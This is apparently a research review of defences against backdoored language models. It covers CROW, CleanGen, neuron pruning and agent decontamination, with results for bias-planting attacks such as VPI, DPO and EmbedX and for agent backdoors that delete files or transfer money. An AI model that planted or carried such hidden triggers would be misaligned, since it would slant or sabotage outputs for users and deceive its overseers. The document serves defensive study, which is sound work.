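CROW needs no second model. Min and colleagues found that a clean model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, change smoothly from one layer to another. When a backdoored model received its trigger, they changed abruptly, particularly in the early and middle layers. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model to make such jumps less likely, using clean examples only:

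1. The defender runs the model on a clean text and measures how much the hidden states change between layers.
2. The defender shifts every number in the text's embeddings slightly, in whichever direction makes those changes larger. This stands in for the unknown trigger.
3. The defender runs the model again on the disturbed embeddings and repeats the measurement.
4. Training adjusts the weights to predict the clean text well while keeping the disturbed hidden states consistent.

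The measure of change is

consistency loss = average of (1 − cosine similarity of each token's hidden states in consecutive layers)

taken over all tokens and layers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so perfectly smooth processing would have a loss of zero. The training loss is the ordinary language-modelling loss plus α times the consistency loss on the disturbed input. Min and colleagues recommend an α of about 5.5.

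The CROW paper argues that a trigger works by causing a small disturbance that grows as it passes through the model's layers. If each of 32 layers enlarged the disturbance by 20%, it would end up about 340 times as large. At 2% per layer, it would not even double. The CROW method pushes the growth per layer towards zero.

Using 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics card, CROW cut the average success rate of backdoors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 33% to 0.5% for sentiment and from 84% to 4.7% for refusals. In CodeLlama, the success rate of the line-of-code backdoor fell to 0.9% in the smaller model and 3.0% in the larger one. One refusal backdoor still succeeded 19.6% of the time until Min and colleagues raised α by 1.

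Min and colleagues say that CROW preserves helpfulness, but on Llama 2 models with sentiment backdoors it raised helpfulness less than ordinary fine-tuning did. These models averaged 2.51 on MT-Bench before treatment, 3.77 after CROW, and 5.27 after ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples. Increasing α removed more of the backdoor but also lowered helpfulness. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about CROW might train a backdoor that causes smaller jumps, but they did not test this.

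### Five attacks that plant bias

Das and colleagues tested both defences under harder conditions, in a study with over 1,000 evaluations. Their attacker builds the model and can poison all of its training data, so the study varied the poisoned share from 5% to 100%. The topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, and the main model was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat.

The prompt's topic triggers three of the five attacks. Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) trained the model on slanted answers from GPT-4, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained it on slanted answers from Llama 2 itself, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to prefer such answers to its normal ones. Particular words trigger the other two attacks. The Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA) needs several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, while EmbedX first learns an artificial trigger embedding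 and then moves the embeddings of real words towards it.

As before, GPT-5-nano scored negativity from 0 to 1, giving the clean model 0.13. In each table cell, the first number is for training on slanted answers alone, and the second is for training on a normal answer followed by a slanted one. Accuracy is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The clean model scored 0.46 on it, and guessing would score 0.25.

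| Attack | Negativity before removal | After CROW | After CleanGen | Accuracy after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VPI** | 0.37, 0.48 | 0.39, 0.44 | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.40, 0.33 |
| **DPO** | 0.29, 0.26 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.29, 0.29 |
| **EmbedX** | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.38, 0.38 |
| **SFT** | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.32, 0.32 |
| **CBA** | 0.21, 0.17 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.40, 0.40 |

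CleanGen brought negativity under every attack to within 0.01 of the clean model's, and accuracy stayed at 0.44 or above. CROW left nearly all of the bias from VPI and lowered accuracy in every case. It sometimes made the bias worse. When every training example was poisoned and paired a normal answer with a slanted one, CROW raised negativity about Biden from 0.45 to 0.67.

Attacks aimed at positive bias barely changed the scores, with averages from 0.11 to 0.15. This is partly because a model that starts at 0.13 has little room on this scale to become less negative. Das and colleagues also found that the clean model gave the positive training answers lower probabilities than the negative ones, which would make the positive answers harder to learn.

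CROW failed against VPI, whose trigger is a topic, but Min and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of the sentiment attack of the same name to below 1%. Their version followed the benchmark *BackdoorLLM*, where the trigger is a fixed phrase. A question about a topic such as Biden may cause no internal jump for CROW to smooth out.

The trigger cannot fully explain this, though, because SFT also responds to a topic. SFT produced little bias until all the training data were poisoned. Negativity then averaged 0.42 for slanted answers alone, and CROW reduced it to 0.11. Under the same conditions, VPI averaged 0.39, and CROW raised it to 0.46. The two attacks had similar triggers, payloads and strength, so CROW's different effects may come from the source of the training answers or the details of training.

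### How far the result carries over

Das and colleagues gave CleanGen the best possible reference model, the clean original of the suspect model, so any difference in probabilities came from the attacker's training. A real defender may not have the original, and one who does could often use it instead of the suspect model. Li and colleagues' tests with other reference models are therefore better evidence that CleanGen can work in practice, but they covered only one sentiment backdoor.

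Das and colleagues say that CleanGen doubles the computational overhead because two models must be in memory at once. This is compatible with the average slowdown of 30% that Li and colleagues measured, because CleanGen mainly needs extra memory, and the reference model can check four tokens in a single pass.

Since every payload was sentiment, the study also cannot show whether a slant is harder to remove than a fixed string.

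### Over-correction

CROW left some models more negative than the clean model even though the attacker had trained them to be positive. Das and colleagues call this over-correction. They suggest that the positive backdoors were so weak that trying to remove them pushed the models too far the other way.

The rise in scores after the CROW defence is clearest for CBA, whose positive models averaged 0.11 and 0.12 before it and 0.14 and 0.15 afterwards. The DPO score also rose, from 0.15 to 0.19 for slanted answers alone, but those models were already more negative than the clean model before the defence.

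Nearly all of CBA's rise in negativity came from abortion, where scores rose from between 0.12 and 0.15 to between 0.17 and 0.22. Scores for Biden and OpenAI stayed between 0.10 and 0.15. After CROW, CBA models trained to be negative about abortion averaged 0.19, as did those trained to be positive.

This suggests that CROW itself may make a model more negative about abortion, whatever the attacker intended. Running CROW on the clean model would help test this. Either way, a defender who removes a suspected slant needs to measure the model's opinions again afterwards, because the treatment can leave a new slant.

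### Pruning neurons and decontaminating agents

More selective pruning might avoid the damage in Li and colleagues' tests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for tokens that act like a trigger, finds the neurons their effect depends on, and removes only those neurons. The paper reports that removing 0.1% of neurons cut attack success by over 95% while keeping about 97% of normal performance.

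The search starts from harmful prompts and looks for tokens that make the model treat them as harmless. This suits backdoors that make a model answer dangerous requests. A biased summarizer's input articles are harmless with or without the trigger, so the defender would need some other contrast to guide the search.

Huang and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from tool-using agents, all based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The payloads were fixed actions, such as deleting a file, changing a password or transferring money. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train that one away, hoping the attacker's backdoor will disappear with it.

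Across 115 experiments, planting the defender's second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. In many of the other cases, the attacker's trigger activated the defender's payload instead. After the defender trained this second backdoor away, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several together. When a model contained two to four, planting another erased only about 36% of them. But when the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained that backdoor away, another disappeared too in 52 of 60 tests.

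Huang and colleagues also sorted the results by trigger type and by the set of tasks the payload came from. Trigger type affected whether the original attack survived. For example, when the attacker's and the defender's triggers were both place names, it never survived unchanged. They found no comparable pattern for payloads, but every payload was an action with a definite result that a program could check, and none was a slant.

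The model also sometimes still recognized the trigger after the removal. In one decontaminated agent, the attacker's trigger no longer caused the harmful action, but when Huang and colleagues decoded the middle layers, words connected with the backdoor were still among the most likely tokens.
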